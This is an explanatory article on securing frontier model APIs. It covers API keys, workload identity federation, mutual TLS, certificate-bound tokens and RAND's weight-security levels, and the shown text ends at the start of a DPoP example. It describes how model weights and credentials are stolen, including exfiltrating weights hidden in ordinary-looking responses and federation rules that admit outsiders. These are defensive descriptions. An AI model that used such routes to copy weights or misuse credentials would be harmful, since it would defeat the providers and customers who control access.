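# Authenticating clients of frontier model APIs and detecting unauthorised access to weights and inference endpoints

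## What a model API protects and how it can be misused

A large language model consists mostly of its weights, the learned numbers that turn a prompt into a response. The developers of the most capable models (frontier models) usually keep the weights on their own servers or a cloud partner's and sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends a prompt to an inference endpoint, a network address that returns the model's output, and the customer never receives the model. The provider can therefore charge for each use, refuse some requests and cut a customer off. It loses that control if it can't tell who is calling or if someone copies the weights.

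Weights are worth stealing because they cost a great deal to make and very little to run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). To run stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which may be possible to work out from the weights.

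### The path of a request

Take a company whose program summarises contracts with Claude, Anthropic's model. The program is a workload: it runs on a server with no person present. It opens an encrypted connection to the API, and the first identity check protects the customer, because the API's server has to present a certificate that ties its address to Anthropic. The program usually presents no certificate in return. (When both sides do, engineers speak of mutual TLS.)

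The program then sends its prompt with a credential. *Authentication*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, describes the simplest kind, an API key, which is a secret string sent with every request. The key is a bearer token, meaning that the API accepts it from anyone who presents it. An expired key produces error 401. If the key is not tied to a single workspace (a subdivision of the customer's account), the request must also name a workspace, and the API checks whether the key's owner has access to it. If the owner does not, the API returns error 404 with the same message it gives for a nonexistent workspace, so a stranger cannot use the endpoint to find out which workspaces exist. Customers can also restrict their keys to a list of network addresses.

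Some credentials last only a short time. With workload identity federation, a program exchanges an identity token from its own cloud platform for one of these credentials from Anthropic. With device attestation, an iPhone app first proves that it is a genuine copy. The provider also has secrets at this stage, its signing keys. One is the private key for the certificate that the API's server presents. A provider that signs its access tokens needs another, and anyone who copies that key can create valid tokens for any customer. RAND lists the theft of such secrets among the attacks on the access control system itself.

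Once the checks succeed, the provider's front end passes the prompt to an inference server, which needs the weights in readable form. The weights should be encrypted in storage, so the server must first obtain a decryption key. RAND recommends keeping all such keys in a key management system, a service that stores keys and controls their use. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a stricter arrangement, in which the provider verifies the server before releasing the key.

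After that, the weights sit in the server's memory, and the provider may not be the only party with access to that machine. *Security Model*, from the model developer Cohere, lists four parties in the path of a typical hosted request: the infrastructure provider, the serving software, the model provider and the operator of the service. Without special hardware protection, the infrastructure provider can read anything in the machine's memory.

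The response returns along the same path, with a header that identifies the workspace. If the request fails, the error message includes a request ID so the customer and provider can look up the same event.

A model API therefore has four kinds of secret to protect: the customer's credential, the provider's signing keys, the keys that decrypt the weights, and the weights themselves. The provider or the customer can replace any of the first three after a theft. Replacing the weights would not disable a stolen copy, which remains useful until the model is too old to be of interest.

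### Authentication, authorisation and attribution

Authentication establishes who is calling, authorisation determines what the caller may do, and attribution identifies the person or organisation responsible. In the contract example, the API authenticates the program when it recognises the key, and authorises it when it confirms that the key's owner may use the workspace. Attribution depends mostly on things outside the request, such as what the customer told the provider at sign-up and how the customer's staff handle their keys.

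Anthropic issues three types of key. A personal key acts as a particular user, and a service account key acts as a named non-human identity that the customer sets up for a workload. Each stops working when the customer removes that user or service account from its organisation. The older workspace key belongs to a workspace rather than to a user or service account, and it keeps working after the employee who created it has left. The API can authenticate and authorise a request made with a workspace key, and Anthropic can bill the right organisation, but the key doesn't identify which employee or program sent the request. Sharing a personal key across a team is arguably worse, because the log attributes everyone's requests to one person.

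Even perfect records of this kind identify only the customer's account. No credential can prove that the company that opened the account is the one it claims to be.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and challenges

A caller who uses an API key proves they know a secret by sending it, so anyone who sees the key once can impersonate them. Cryptography lets a caller prove they have a secret without sending it.

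A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to recover an unpredictable input from its hash or to find two inputs with the same hash. A provider can therefore store hashes of its customers' API keys instead of the keys. It hashes each incoming key and checks the result against the stored hashes. An attacker who copies the table of hashes gets no working keys.

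A public-key signature uses two matching keys. The holder of the private key signs a message with it, and anyone with the public key can verify the signature but cannot produce one. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name until a set date. An authority that the verifier already trusts signs the certificate, so the verifier needs no earlier contact with the key's owner. A challenge is a fresh random value that the verifier picks and the caller must answer.

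This example of a signed challenge uses RSA, a long-established signature method, with numbers small enough to check by hand. The program's public key, which the provider has on file, is the pair 55 and 3, and its private key is 27.

- The provider sends the challenge 7.
- The program raises 7 to the power 27, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, which is 28. It sends back 28.
- The provider cubes 28, which gives 21,952, and divides by 55. The remainder is 7, the number it sent, so it accepts the answer.

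Suppose an eavesdropper recorded the client's earlier reply, 28. At the next connection the provider sends 12, and the eavesdropper replies with 28. The provider cubes 28, divides by 55 and again gets a remainder of 7 instead of 12, so it refuses the connection. The correct reply was 23, whose cube, 12,167, leaves a remainder of 12, but computing that reply requires the private key.

Numbers this small give no protection, because anyone can split 55 into 5 and 11 and work out the private key. Real RSA keys use numbers of several hundred digits. Real programs also sign a hash of the challenge together with details such as the server's address, so that an answer meant for one server is useless at another. The challenges must also come from an enormous range. If only 55 were possible, an eavesdropper would soon have recorded the answer to every one. CSF Tools' *Replay-Resistant Authentication*,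 which reproduces a requirement from a US government security standard, likewise requires that it be impractical to get in by recording earlier messages and sending them again.

A correct answer to a challenge proves that someone used the private key, but not that the rightful owner authorised it. An intruder who controls the customer's server can have it sign each new challenge, and the provider will receive correct answers.

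### Five cases of unauthorised access

API keys leak in ordinary ways. Anthropic warns, for instance, that anyone who uses a webpage can read an API key in the page's code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how research know-how leaks, reports that experts rated the exploitation of exposed credentials as feasible even for the least capable class of attacker. When a thief uses a key, the provider still sees the time and volume of the requests, the models used, the network addresses and, unless it has agreed not to keep them, the prompts and responses. But every request is valid, and the records attribute them all to the victim. A departure from the customer's usual behaviour can reveal the theft. Once someone notices, disabling the key quickly ends the thief's access through it.

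With **an account under a false identity**, the caller uses their own account and key and has the same permissions as any paying customer, but the provider has a false record of who they are. The provider has more information than in any other case because it sees all the traffic and the applicant's sign-up details, though any of the sign-up details may be false. Such accounts also weaken limits that apply per credential. RAND recommends capping the number of requests under the same credentials to hinder attackers who query a model in bulk to copy it. An attacker with a hundred accounts can send a hundred times as many requests, unless the provider can tell that the accounts belong together.

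**An insider or vendor may exceed their access.** An employee of the provider may be allowed to open a system that holds the weights but not to send a copy to a friend. Authentication doesn't prevent this, because the employee is who they claim to be. The provider can look for evidence in its internal logs, which show who opened which system, when, and how much data they moved. The logs are good evidence only if the insider cannot edit them, so RAND's more demanding recommendations protect them in hardware. The provider can also log what a vendor does on the provider's systems, but it depends on the vendor's records and honesty for anything done on the vendor's own systems.

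The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about reducing the number of people with access to model weights. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls drastically, for example to a few dozen at most, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

An attacker who controls an inference server can access the model's weights but still has to get them out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) points out that the attacker can hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking responses, which an accomplice collects through a normal customer account. Inference providers often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres, and a large model's weights take up about a terabyte, so this channel has enough capacity to matter. The API traffic looks normal, with real customers,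 valid keys and plausible answers. The provider can't trust what the compromised server reports about its own activity, but it can observe the traffic leaving the server and recompute responses on a trusted machine to see whether they match.

**Copied weights run elsewhere.** The thief runs the model on other hardware, where the provider has no key to disable, can't read the prompts and can't use any of its other monitoring. The provider may still find traces of the original theft in its own logs. It can also send prompts to the copy and study the answers, but only if the thief sells access. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

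Real attacks often combine these cases. An attacker may use a bribed employee's password to reach an inference server, then use the server to reach the weights. This is a reason to monitor the early stages closely, while the provider can still observe the attack.

### RAND's five security levels

How much protection is enough depends on who is attacking. RAND's report defines five classes of attacker and a matching security level (SL) for each. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and a catalogue of 38 ways to get at weights. The attacker definitions are unusually concrete:

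| Level | Attackers that a system at this level should thwart | People | Time | Budget in US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to 1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to 10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to 1 million |
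| SL4 | Leading state cyber institutions, in their standard operations | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to 10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to 1 billion |

The people, times and budgets are rough guides. The insider in the third row has far less money and skill than a syndicate but starts with access to sensitive systems. The level of assurance also falls towards the bottom of the table. A system at SL1 can "likely" thwart its attackers, whereas at SL5 RAND requires only a plausible claim that the system could thwart most of them.

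Each level includes the measures of those below it. SL1 requires access control and an access log. SL2 adds the key management system and hardware security keys for sensitive actions. At SL3, staff can access the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and an attacker must get through two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the weight store, and confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it. SL5 requires eight layers and, except for the copies in production use, a store with no connection to the outside world. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

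The experts largely agreed on the lower two levels but disagreed about fundamentals on SL4 and SL5. Their views ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The rows for SL4 and SL5 are best read as a negotiated estimate.

The levels also measure protection against theft of the weights and little else. RAND excluded misuse of legitimate APIs from its scope, so a provider could meet SL4 and still have thieves running up bills on its customers' API keys.

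The definitions are still in use. RAND reissued the report in June 2024 with new acknowledgments, corrected formatting and an addition to an appendix. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both the levels and the attacker definitions from the 2024 report. They renamed the levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", and added a parallel scale, ISL1 to ISL5, for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. They describe the new scale as an extension of the old one, and a company may aim for different levels on the two. Outside RAND, the SL5 Task Force is working on the top level. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, data centre operators and chip providers, and is developing a technical roadmap and a standard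 for reaching SL5.

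## Issuing credentials: API keys and short-lived tokens

RAND's security levels leave out the customer's credential, the one secret in the system that a provider gives to outsiders. The provider can't control where the customer stores the credential or who reads it there. But the provider decides whose identity it carries, where it works and when it stops working, and those decisions limit what a thief gains by copying it.

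### Whose identity a key carries

OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, now offer keys that carry a named identity.

When creating a personal key, an Anthropic customer can choose whether it works in a single workspace or in every workspace where the user's role permits API use. Service account keys offer the same choice, limited to the workspaces that the service account can access. A leaked key can do less damage if it works in only one workspace. If a company removes an employee and later invites them back, Anthropic does not restore their old personal keys, so any copy that leaked before the removal stays useless.

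OpenAI divides a customer's organisation into projects. A project key can belong to a user or a service account, according to *Projects* in OpenAI's API reference. Schmalbach's *OpenAI’s Take on API Key Management* notes that a user's key stops working when the organisation or project removes that user. A user-owned key has full permissions unless someone selects "Restricted" or "Read Only", according to OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions*.

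For service accounts, OpenAI's *Manage service accounts with Terraform* (Terraform sets up cloud resources from configuration files) recommends that the administrator create the account with no role, grant it only the few permissions its workload needs, such as permission to create responses, and then issue a key with equally narrow scopes. The key's scopes can reduce the account's permissions but never add to them. A thief with such a key can still run models at the customer's expense, but can't reach the rest of the project.

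Google is replacing the standard keys for its Gemini API with authorisation keys. A standard key ties a request to a Google Cloud project for billing but, as Google acknowledges, doesn't identify the caller. An unrestricted standard key could also work for several Google services, so a key that a developer had published for another purpose might also run Gemini models. Google stopped accepting unrestricted keys for the Gemini API on 19 June 2026 and set September 2026 as the month when it would stop accepting standard keys of any kind. An authorisation key belongs to a service account and works only with the Gemini API by default. However, the service account's usage metrics don't include requests made with authorisation keys, so customers can't use those metrics to see which workload made the requests.

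| Key | Acts as | Works in | Expiry | Address restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, personal | The user | One workspace, or all that the user's role allows | Chosen at creation; "never" is possible | Yes |
| Anthropic, service account | The service account | One workspace, or all that the account can access | As above | Yes |
| Anthropic, workspace (legacy) | No one | Its own workspace | As above | Yes |
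| OpenAI, user-owned | The user | One project | Optional | By project or organisation |
| OpenAI, service account | The service account | One project | Optional | By project or organisation |
| Google, standard (due for withdrawal) | No one; a project pays | Whichever Google services its restrictions allow | None in Google's key guide | By key |
| Google, authorisation | The service account | Gemini API by default | None in Google's key guide | By key |

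### Expiry dates and address allowlists

Anthropic offers API keys with preset lifetimes of 3 hours, 1 day, 7 days or 30 days, a custom lifetime, or no expiry date. Nobody can change the expiry date after the key is created. An organisation can set a maximum lifetime, which removes the "never" option. *API key expiration policy*, from the French model developer Mistral, describes a similar rule. If the maximum is 90 days, a key created without an expiry date expires in 90 days.

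An expiry date limits how long a thief can use a stolen key if nobody notices the theft. A 30-day key still gives a thief up to 30 days, and shorter lifetimes mean that someone has to replace the key more often to keep the program working. Anthropic emails the key's creator a week before it expires if the key had a lifetime of at least 14 days, a day before if it had at least 7, and not at all for anything shorter. The keys that need replacing most often therefore come with the least warning, which is a reason to automate the replacement.

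An address allowlist stops a thief from using a copied key from their own computer. According to OpenAI's *IP allowlist*, a list holds up to 50 addresses or ranges, OpenAI refuses requests from anywhere else even with a valid key, and changes take up to 15 minutes to take effect. A customer can set a list for the whole organisation or for one project, but an active project list completely replaces the organisation's list for that project. A careless project administrator can therefore allow addresses that the organisation's list blocks.

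OpenAI checks the address that reaches its servers. If a company gateway replaces the original address with its own, everything behind that gateway counts as a permitted caller, including a visitor's laptop that shares the connection. Programs on cloud services without a fixed outgoing address can't easily use an allowlist. The list covers API requests but not sign-in to the OpenAI website, so someone who steals an owner's login could presumably edit it. Allowlists seem most useful for a production server with a stable address and a key that must stay valid for a long time.

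### Exchanging one token for another

With workload identity federation, the customer stores no key, because the workload authenticates with the identity it already has on its own platform. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announced in June that the method was generally available for all Claude API endpoints.

The workload's platform puts the identity in an identity token, a short signed message in JSON Web Token (JWT) format. The message consists of claims, which name the system that signed the token (the issuer), the workload (the subject) and the intended recipient (the audience), and give the times of issue and expiry.

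An administrator first creates three records, which Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* calls a federation issuer, a service account and a federation rule. Together they allow a token from a particular issuer, with matching claims, to act as a particular service account. If the contract-summarising program runs on Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across a group of servers, the exchange then goes as follows.

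1. The Kubernetes cluster signs an identity token with its private key and puts it in a file that the program can read. The subject might be `system:serviceaccount:prod:summariser`.
2. The program's client library sends the token to Anthropic, along with the identifiers of the rule, the organisation and the service account.
3. Anthropic fetches the issuer's public keys and verifies the signature.
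4. Anthropic checks the standard claims. The issuer has to match the registered address character for character, and the token must not have expired.
5. Anthropic compares the remaining claims with the rule. Every condition in the rule has to hold.
6. Anthropic returns an access token for the service account. The program sends it with each request, as it would an API key, and the library repeats the exchange before the token expires.

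Anthropic's *WIF reference* adds stricter requirements to these steps. Anthropic accepts only public-key signatures. It rejects unsigned tokens and tokens signed with a secret that the signer and verifier share, since anyone able to check such a signature could also forge one. It allows for clock differences of up to 30 seconds. It also rejects identity tokens whose total lifetime exceeds the issuer's maximum, which is one hour by default.

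When an exchange fails any of these checks, the caller gets the same message, "Authentication failed". As with unknown workspaces, the vague message stops a stranger from probing the setup. The customer can see the actual reason in the Claude Console.

The rule also limits what the access token can do. With the scope `workspace:inference`, the token can run models and do little else, even if the service account is an administrator. The default scope is wider and gives the same access as a workspace API key, including to stored files, so a customer who only wants model responses should probably change it.

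OpenAI uses the same scheme with somewhat different records. An administrator registers a "workload identity provider" and adds mappings from it to service accounts. OpenAI issues a token only if exactly one active mapping matches. If two match, it refuses the exchange instead of choosing one or merging their permissions. According to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, address allowlists still apply to the resulting tokens, which is useful because they are bearer tokens. OpenAI also accepts a client certificate in place of an identity token, which the next section covers with mutual TLS.

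### Single-use identity tokens

An identity token is a bearer token until it expires, so someone who copies it from a log or an error report could try to exchange it. Many issuers include a claim called `jti`, an identifier unique to each token. Anthropic records the identifiers it has seen and refuses to exchange the same token twice.

Suppose a thief copies the summariser's identity token from a log. If the program has already exchanged the token, the thief can't use it. If the thief exchanges it first, they get one access token, but the program's own exchange then fails and the Console shows the reason `jti_reused`. That gives the customer a warning, though an ambiguous one, because Anthropic says the usual cause of reuse is a program retrying with an old token.

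A customer whose platform renews its identity tokens too slowly can switch off the check for reused tokens, though Anthropic describes this as a last resort. The setting applies to the whole issuer, so switching the check off for one workload removes the protection from all the others. A thief can then exchange a copied token repeatedly until it expires, and the Console no longer reports the duplicates. Anthropic also accepts tokens without a `jti` claim, which the check does not cover, so customers should look for the claim in one of their own tokens before assuming that they have this protection.

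OpenAI's reference for the exchange lists no equivalent check. OpenAI's guide for users of SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identities, instead recommends short-lived identity tokens to reduce the risk of replay (*Configuring workload identity federation for SPIFFE*).

### Rules that admit the wrong workload

GitHub Actions, a service that runs build and test jobs for code stored on GitHub, signs identity tokens for all its customers under one issuer address. A valid signature therefore shows only that some GitHub job is calling. Only the rule's conditions narrow that down to the right job.

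The subject claim of a GitHub token names the organisation, the repository (a store of code) and usually the branch, a parallel version of that code. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let a rule match a subject exactly or, with an asterisk at the end, match everything that starts the same way. The choice of pattern matters a great deal:

| Pattern for the subject | Jobs that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| `repo:my-org/my-repo:ref:refs/heads/main` | Jobs on the main branch of one repository |
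| `repo:my-org/my-repo:*` | Jobs on any branch of that repository |
| `repo:my-org/*` | Jobs in any of the organisation's repositories |
| `repo:my-org*` | As above, plus those of any stranger whose organisation is called, say, `my-org-tools` |
| `repo:*` | Jobs of any GitHub customer |

The pattern in the second row is risky because companies commonly let only a few people change the main branch but let many more create other branches. A contractor who can't change production code could create a branch, write a job in it and receive the production service account's token. OpenAI's own worked example uses this pattern but closes the gap with a further condition, which requires the repository and branch together to equal `my-org/my-repo@refs/heads/main`.

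The missing slash in the fourth row is a typing error that gives outsiders access. The workload must also send the right rule and service account identifiers with its token, but these shouldn't count as a barrier, because Anthropic classes the file that contains them as non-secret and safe to store with the code.

Both companies block the crudest mistakes. Anthropic rejects a rule that tests only the audience, because it could accept every token from an issuer, and OpenAI rejects an asterisk on its own. But neither company's published matching rules exclude the pattern in the last row.

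Even an exact match can admit too many programs if the platform gives them the same identity. OpenAI gives the example of Oracle's cloud, where a program that uses the standard method inherits the identity of the machine it runs on. Other programs often share that machine, and a mapping that names it exactly will admit all of them. A stricter pattern can't separate them, so the customer first has to obtain a more specific identity from the platform.

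### Token lifetimes and the cost of theft

Anthropic sets the lifetime of each access token from the lifetime configured in the rule, *L*, and the time left on the identity token, *r*, both in seconds.

lifetime = max(60, min(*L*, 2*r*))

Anthropic sets the issued token's lifetime to the configured lifetime *L* or twice the identity token's remaining life, whichever is shorter, with a minimum of 60 seconds. The rule can set *L* anywhere from 60 seconds to 24 hours, and the API's default is 3,600 seconds.

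With the default setting of 3,600 seconds and an identity token that has 300 seconds left, the access token lasts 600 seconds, twice the remaining time. This case is realistic because Anthropic's *Use WIF with SPIFFE* gives five minutes as the default lifetime of identity tokens from SPIRE, a widely used issuer of workload identities. With 2,400 seconds left, twice the remaining time is 4,800 seconds, so the configured 3,600 applies. With 20 seconds left, twice the remaining time is only 40 seconds, so the 60-second minimum applies.

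The doubling lets an access token outlast the identity token behind it. Anthropic describes the margin as small, but it can reach half an hour at the default setting, because an identity token with 30 minutes left yields an access token that lasts 60. So if a customer shuts down a suspicious workload, its last access token may remain valid after its identity token has expired. OpenAI's access tokens last at most an hour and never outlast the identity token. OpenRouter, which resells access to many developers' models, sets the maximum at 15 minutes and also stops at the identity token's expiry.

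To estimate how much money these minutes save, assume that a thief runs up charges of $30,000 an hour on a large customer's account from the moment of the theft until the credential expires or someone disables it.

| Stolen credential | Time available | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute token | 10 minutes | $5,000 |
| One-hour token | 1 hour | $30,000 |
| API key, unnoticed for three weeks | 504 hours | $15,120,000 |

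The assumed hourly rate is high. Truffle Security cites a developer's Reddit post reporting $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of the theft of a Gemini key. That averages about $1,700 an hour, which would put the losses at roughly $285 for the ten-minute token, $1,700 for the one-hour token and $861,000 for the unnoticed key. A spending limit could reduce any of these figures. At any constant hourly rate, however, the unnoticed key costs 504 times as much as the one-hour token and 3,024 times as much as the ten-minute one, and nearly all of the difference comes from how long the theft goes unnoticed.

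Deleting a compromised key may not end the loss at once. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that the security firm Aikido created and deleted Google API keys in ten trials and found that deleted keys kept working for up to 23 minutes. This is a second-hand account of a small test at one provider. If it's right, this delay alone could cost $11,500 at the assumed rate, more than twice the total loss from a ten-minute token.

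### What federation doesn't prevent

The figures for tokens apply to a thief who gets one copy and can't come back for another. An attacker who controls the workload can read and exchange each new identity token as it arrives, or wait for the program to exchange it and take the result. OpenAI's guide warns that any process able to fetch a workload's identity token can attempt the exchange. A short lifetime then limits only how long access lasts after the customer has expelled the intruder. An address allowlist doesn't help while the intruder works from the permitted server.

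A long-lived secret may also remain one step earlier in the process. Anthropic gives the example of a static cloud credential that can create identity tokens. If a company deletes its Claude API key but leaves such a credential in a configuration file, a thief who steals it can obtain fresh tokens for three weeks as easily as they could have used the key. The loss is then the one in the bottom row of the table, and the thief may also gain access to the company's other cloud systems. This seems to me the most important limit, because nothing in the model provider's settings reveals it. The customer has to trace how each workload first proves its identity to its own platform and check whether that step uses a stored secret.

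The security of the exchange also depends on the issuer's signing key. Someone who steals that key can forge identity tokens for any workload under that issuer, and the tokens will pass every check in the exchange. OpenAI keeps a copy of the issuer's public keys for ten minutes, so it may accept forged tokens for that long after the issuer withdraws the stolen key. If an administrator uploaded the public keys by hand, forged tokens will be accepted until the administrator removes the public key that matches the stolen one.

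The last problem is that a program may have both a federation setup and an old API key, and the client library may use the key. Anthropic's libraries check for an API key in the program's environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts) before they try federation. Anthropic's client for Claude on Amazon Web Services (AWS) likewise uses an API key ahead of the customer's AWS credentials, and Defakto's *Tutorial*, from a vendor of workload identities, gives the same warning about OpenAI's library. The program still works, so the administrator believes that it uses short-lived tokens, even though the old key is still in use and worth stealing.

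The order of precedence varies between clients. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses federation instead of API keys if it finds either of the two federation settings. Google's libraries use `GOOGLE_API_KEY` over `GEMINI_API_KEY` when both are set, so a customer who puts a new authorisation key in `GEMINI_API_KEY` may still be using an old standard key from `GOOGLE_API_KEY`.

### Choosing a credential and finishing a migration

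Federation suits Kubernetes clusters, automated build jobs and production programs on a major cloud platform, because these already have identities that the provider can verify. Each workload should have its own service account and a rule that matches it exactly. A cluster whose key server can't be reached from the public internet can still use federation, because Anthropic and OpenAI both let an administrator upload the issuer's public keys.

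A server with no platform identity, or a purchased tool that accepts only an API key, needs a service account key. The key should have narrow permissions, an expiry date and, if the server's address is stable, an IP allowlist. The customer should keep it in a secrets manager (software that stores secrets and controls access to them). Claude customers on AWS can sign requests with their AWS credentials, or use those credentials to generate short-lived API keys, which last 12 hours by default.

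A personal key, preferably one that expires in hours or days, is enough for a developer's own experiments. Anthropic also offers a login command for interactive work that requires no API key. Apps that a company distributes to the public should not contain any API key. They can send requests through the company's server or, on Apple devices, use attestation.

OpenAI's federated tokens can't call the endpoints that manage an organisation, so administrative jobs still need an admin API key. Anthropic's federation does cover administration, so its customers can in principle do without static keys.

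To move a running program from an API key to federation, Anthropic recommends setting up federation alongside the key and running `ant auth status` inside the workload. The command should report that the API key is still in use. The administrator then removes the key from every place that supplies it, such as the build system's stored secrets, the container's settings and users' startup files, and runs the command again. The key must be removed rather than set to an empty value, because an empty value can still take precedence over federation, and authentication then fails.

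Even if one workload reports that it is using federation, others may still be using the key. Anthropic lets a customer disable a key and re-enable it later, so the customer can safely check whether anything still uses the key by disabling it and waiting to see what breaks before deleting it. The wait should be longer than the longest interval between runs of any scheduled job, since a program that runs at the end of each month won't fail until then.

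OpenAI records when each key was last used. Once every known workload has moved to a new key, the old key's last-used time should stop advancing. If it keeps advancing, a forgotten program or a thief is still using the old key, and the customer should find out which before deleting it.

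## Binding a credential to a machine or an app

A stolen bearer token works from any machine because the API checks only the token. An IP address allowlist helps only if the customer's program has a stable address.

Tokens can be stolen from careful customers too, because a client has to send its token to every server it calls. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues) cites Heartbleed and Cloudbleed, two bugs that leaked the contents of web servers' memory. A counterfeit or compromised server can also reuse the tokens it receives elsewhere.

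The remedy is proof of possession, in which the client signs with a private key that it never sends. Depending on the method, the client signs the connection, a short statement about each request, or the request itself. The choice matters because a thief can change anything the signature doesn't cover.

### Mutual TLS

In mutual TLS, the client signs during the handshake, the exchange that sets up the encrypted connection. The server requests a certificate, and the client sends one with a signature over the handshake so far, which includes a random value the server generated for this connection. The server verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate. It also checks that the certificate is in date and leads back to a trust anchor, the certificate of an authority the server is configured to trust.

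This is the signed challenge from the RSA example, with the handshake in place of the number 7, so a recorded signature fails on the next connection. The recorded prompts are useless too, since each connection has its own encryption keys. (TLS 1.3 has an optional early-data mode that weakens this protection, and a server can leave it off.)

The server must also check that a valid certificate belongs to the right customer. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, describe two ways to do this. The server can compare the name in the certificate with the name it has on file, which lets the customer renew certificates without registering each new one. But any authority the server trusts could issue a certificate with the same name, so they advise trusting only a few. Alternatively, the customer can register the specific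 certificate with the server, and no outside authority is needed.

The server has to request a certificate before it receives the token, because the client sends the token only after the connection is set up. The server therefore can't use the token to decide whether a customer needs a certificate. Providers get around this by giving mutual TLS its own address, such as `mtls.api.openai.com`.

### Certificate-bound tokens

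If a server requires a certificate and a bearer token but checks them separately, a thief can use a stolen token with a different valid certificate. RFC 8705, a standard by Campbell and colleagues, prevents this. When the client requests a token over mutual TLS, the issuer hashes the client's certificate and stores the hash in the token's `cnf` ("confirmation") claim. The API later hashes the certificate used for the current connection and compares the result with the hash in the token. If they differ, the API must reject the request with a 401 error.

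The API doesn't need to check who issued the certificate, because the hash it compares identifies one certificate and the handshake has shown that the client holds its private key. A renewed certificate has a different hash, so the client's existing tokens stop working and it has to request new ones.

### What OpenAI and xAI check

OpenAI and xAI both offer mutual TLS as an addition to the API key or access token. According to OpenAI's *Mutual TLS*, as of early September 2026, any organisation with an API account can switch it on. An administrator uploads a trust anchor and activates it for one project or for the whole organisation. Every request in that scope then also needs an accepted certificate. An optional filter narrows the accepted certificates by name, for example to those whose organisational unit is "Production".

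OpenAI's certificate-based federation goes a step further and replaces the API key. OpenAI's *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates (beta)* describes the exchange, which would work as follows for the program that summarises contracts:

1. The program opens a mutual TLS connection to OpenAI's exchange address and names the service account that it wants to use. It sends no identity token.
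2. OpenAI verifies the certificate and derives a subject from it, such as the common name `summariser-prod`.
3. If an administrator has mapped that subject to the service account, OpenAI returns an access token. It lasts at most an hour and never outlives the certificate.
4. The program calls the API with the token and a client certificate.

The certificate in step 4 can differ from the one in step 1. OpenAI says the token is not cryptographically bound to the certificate. The token has no `cnf` claim, and it works with any certificate that meets the current mutual TLS policy. Suppose the company also has a test server with a certificate under the same trust anchor. An intruder on that server who finds the summariser's token in a shared log can send it with the test server's certificate and act as the summariser. If the token were certificate-bound, the certificate hash in it would not match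 the test server's certificate, and the request would fail. The company can reduce the risk by giving production its own trust anchor or a narrow filter, but two programs that both satisfy the filter can still use each other's tokens.

A thief cannot use the token without an accepted certificate, so the arrangement is still much better than a bearer token alone. But under certificate-based federation, the private key is the only secret a thief needs to obtain the token and use it. When a customer combines mutual TLS with an API key, a thief needs both the private key and the API key.

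xAI's *mTLS Authentication*, in its version of April 2026, describes a simpler arrangement for enterprise customers. The customer emails xAI's support team the certificate of its authority and the common name that its client certificates will carry. xAI then checks the certificate and the API key on each request, returning error 403 if the certificate fails and 401 if the key does. The setting covers a whole team, so all of its keys share one configuration, and it works only on xAI's global address. An OpenAI administrator can replace a trust anchor in the settings page. An xAI customer has to ask support, which could matter in the hours after a theft.

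xAI recommends the feature for companies that route their traffic through a central gateway. In that arrangement the gateway holds the certificate, so xAI learns that the request came through the gateway and nothing about which program sent it. A stolen API key would work from any machine that the gateway serves.

### When someone steals a certificate's private key

A certificate remains valid until its expiry date unless the verifier learns that the issuing authority has revoked it. The verifier usually checks by downloading a certificate revocation list (CRL) published by the authority or by asking about a single certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). RFC 8705 lets each server decide whether to use either method.

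OpenAI does neither. If a company discovers that a certificate has been stolen and tells its own certificate authority to revoke it, OpenAI still accepts it. A one-year certificate stolen after 30 days therefore remains usable for another 335 days.

The company can still respond in OpenAI's settings. It can deactivate the trust anchor, which stops the thief but also stops every other workload under that anchor. A filter is more precise, but OpenAI's filters check only the names in a certificate, not its serial number, so they can't distinguish a stolen certificate from a replacement with the same names. This seems a good reason to put something unique in each certificate's name, or to spread workloads over several trust anchors (OpenAI allows up to 50). The company can also cancel the API key that the thief would need or, under federation, the mapping that turns the certificate into a token.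 Short-lived certificates are arguably the best protection, since a certificate that lasts a day needs no revocation after that day.

An xAI customer who renews a certificate under the same authority and common name doesn't need to change anything, so the old certificate presumably also works until it expires. xAI's instructions include no procedure for revoking a single certificate.

### DPoP

Client certificates work badly in web browsers, which tend to interrupt the user with a window for choosing one. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the standard by Fett and colleagues, also known as RFC 9449, moves the proof from the connection into the request. The client creates a key pair, and the issuer binds the access token to the public key. With each request the client then sends a short signed statement, the DPoP proof. For a request to a model API, its contents might be:

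```json
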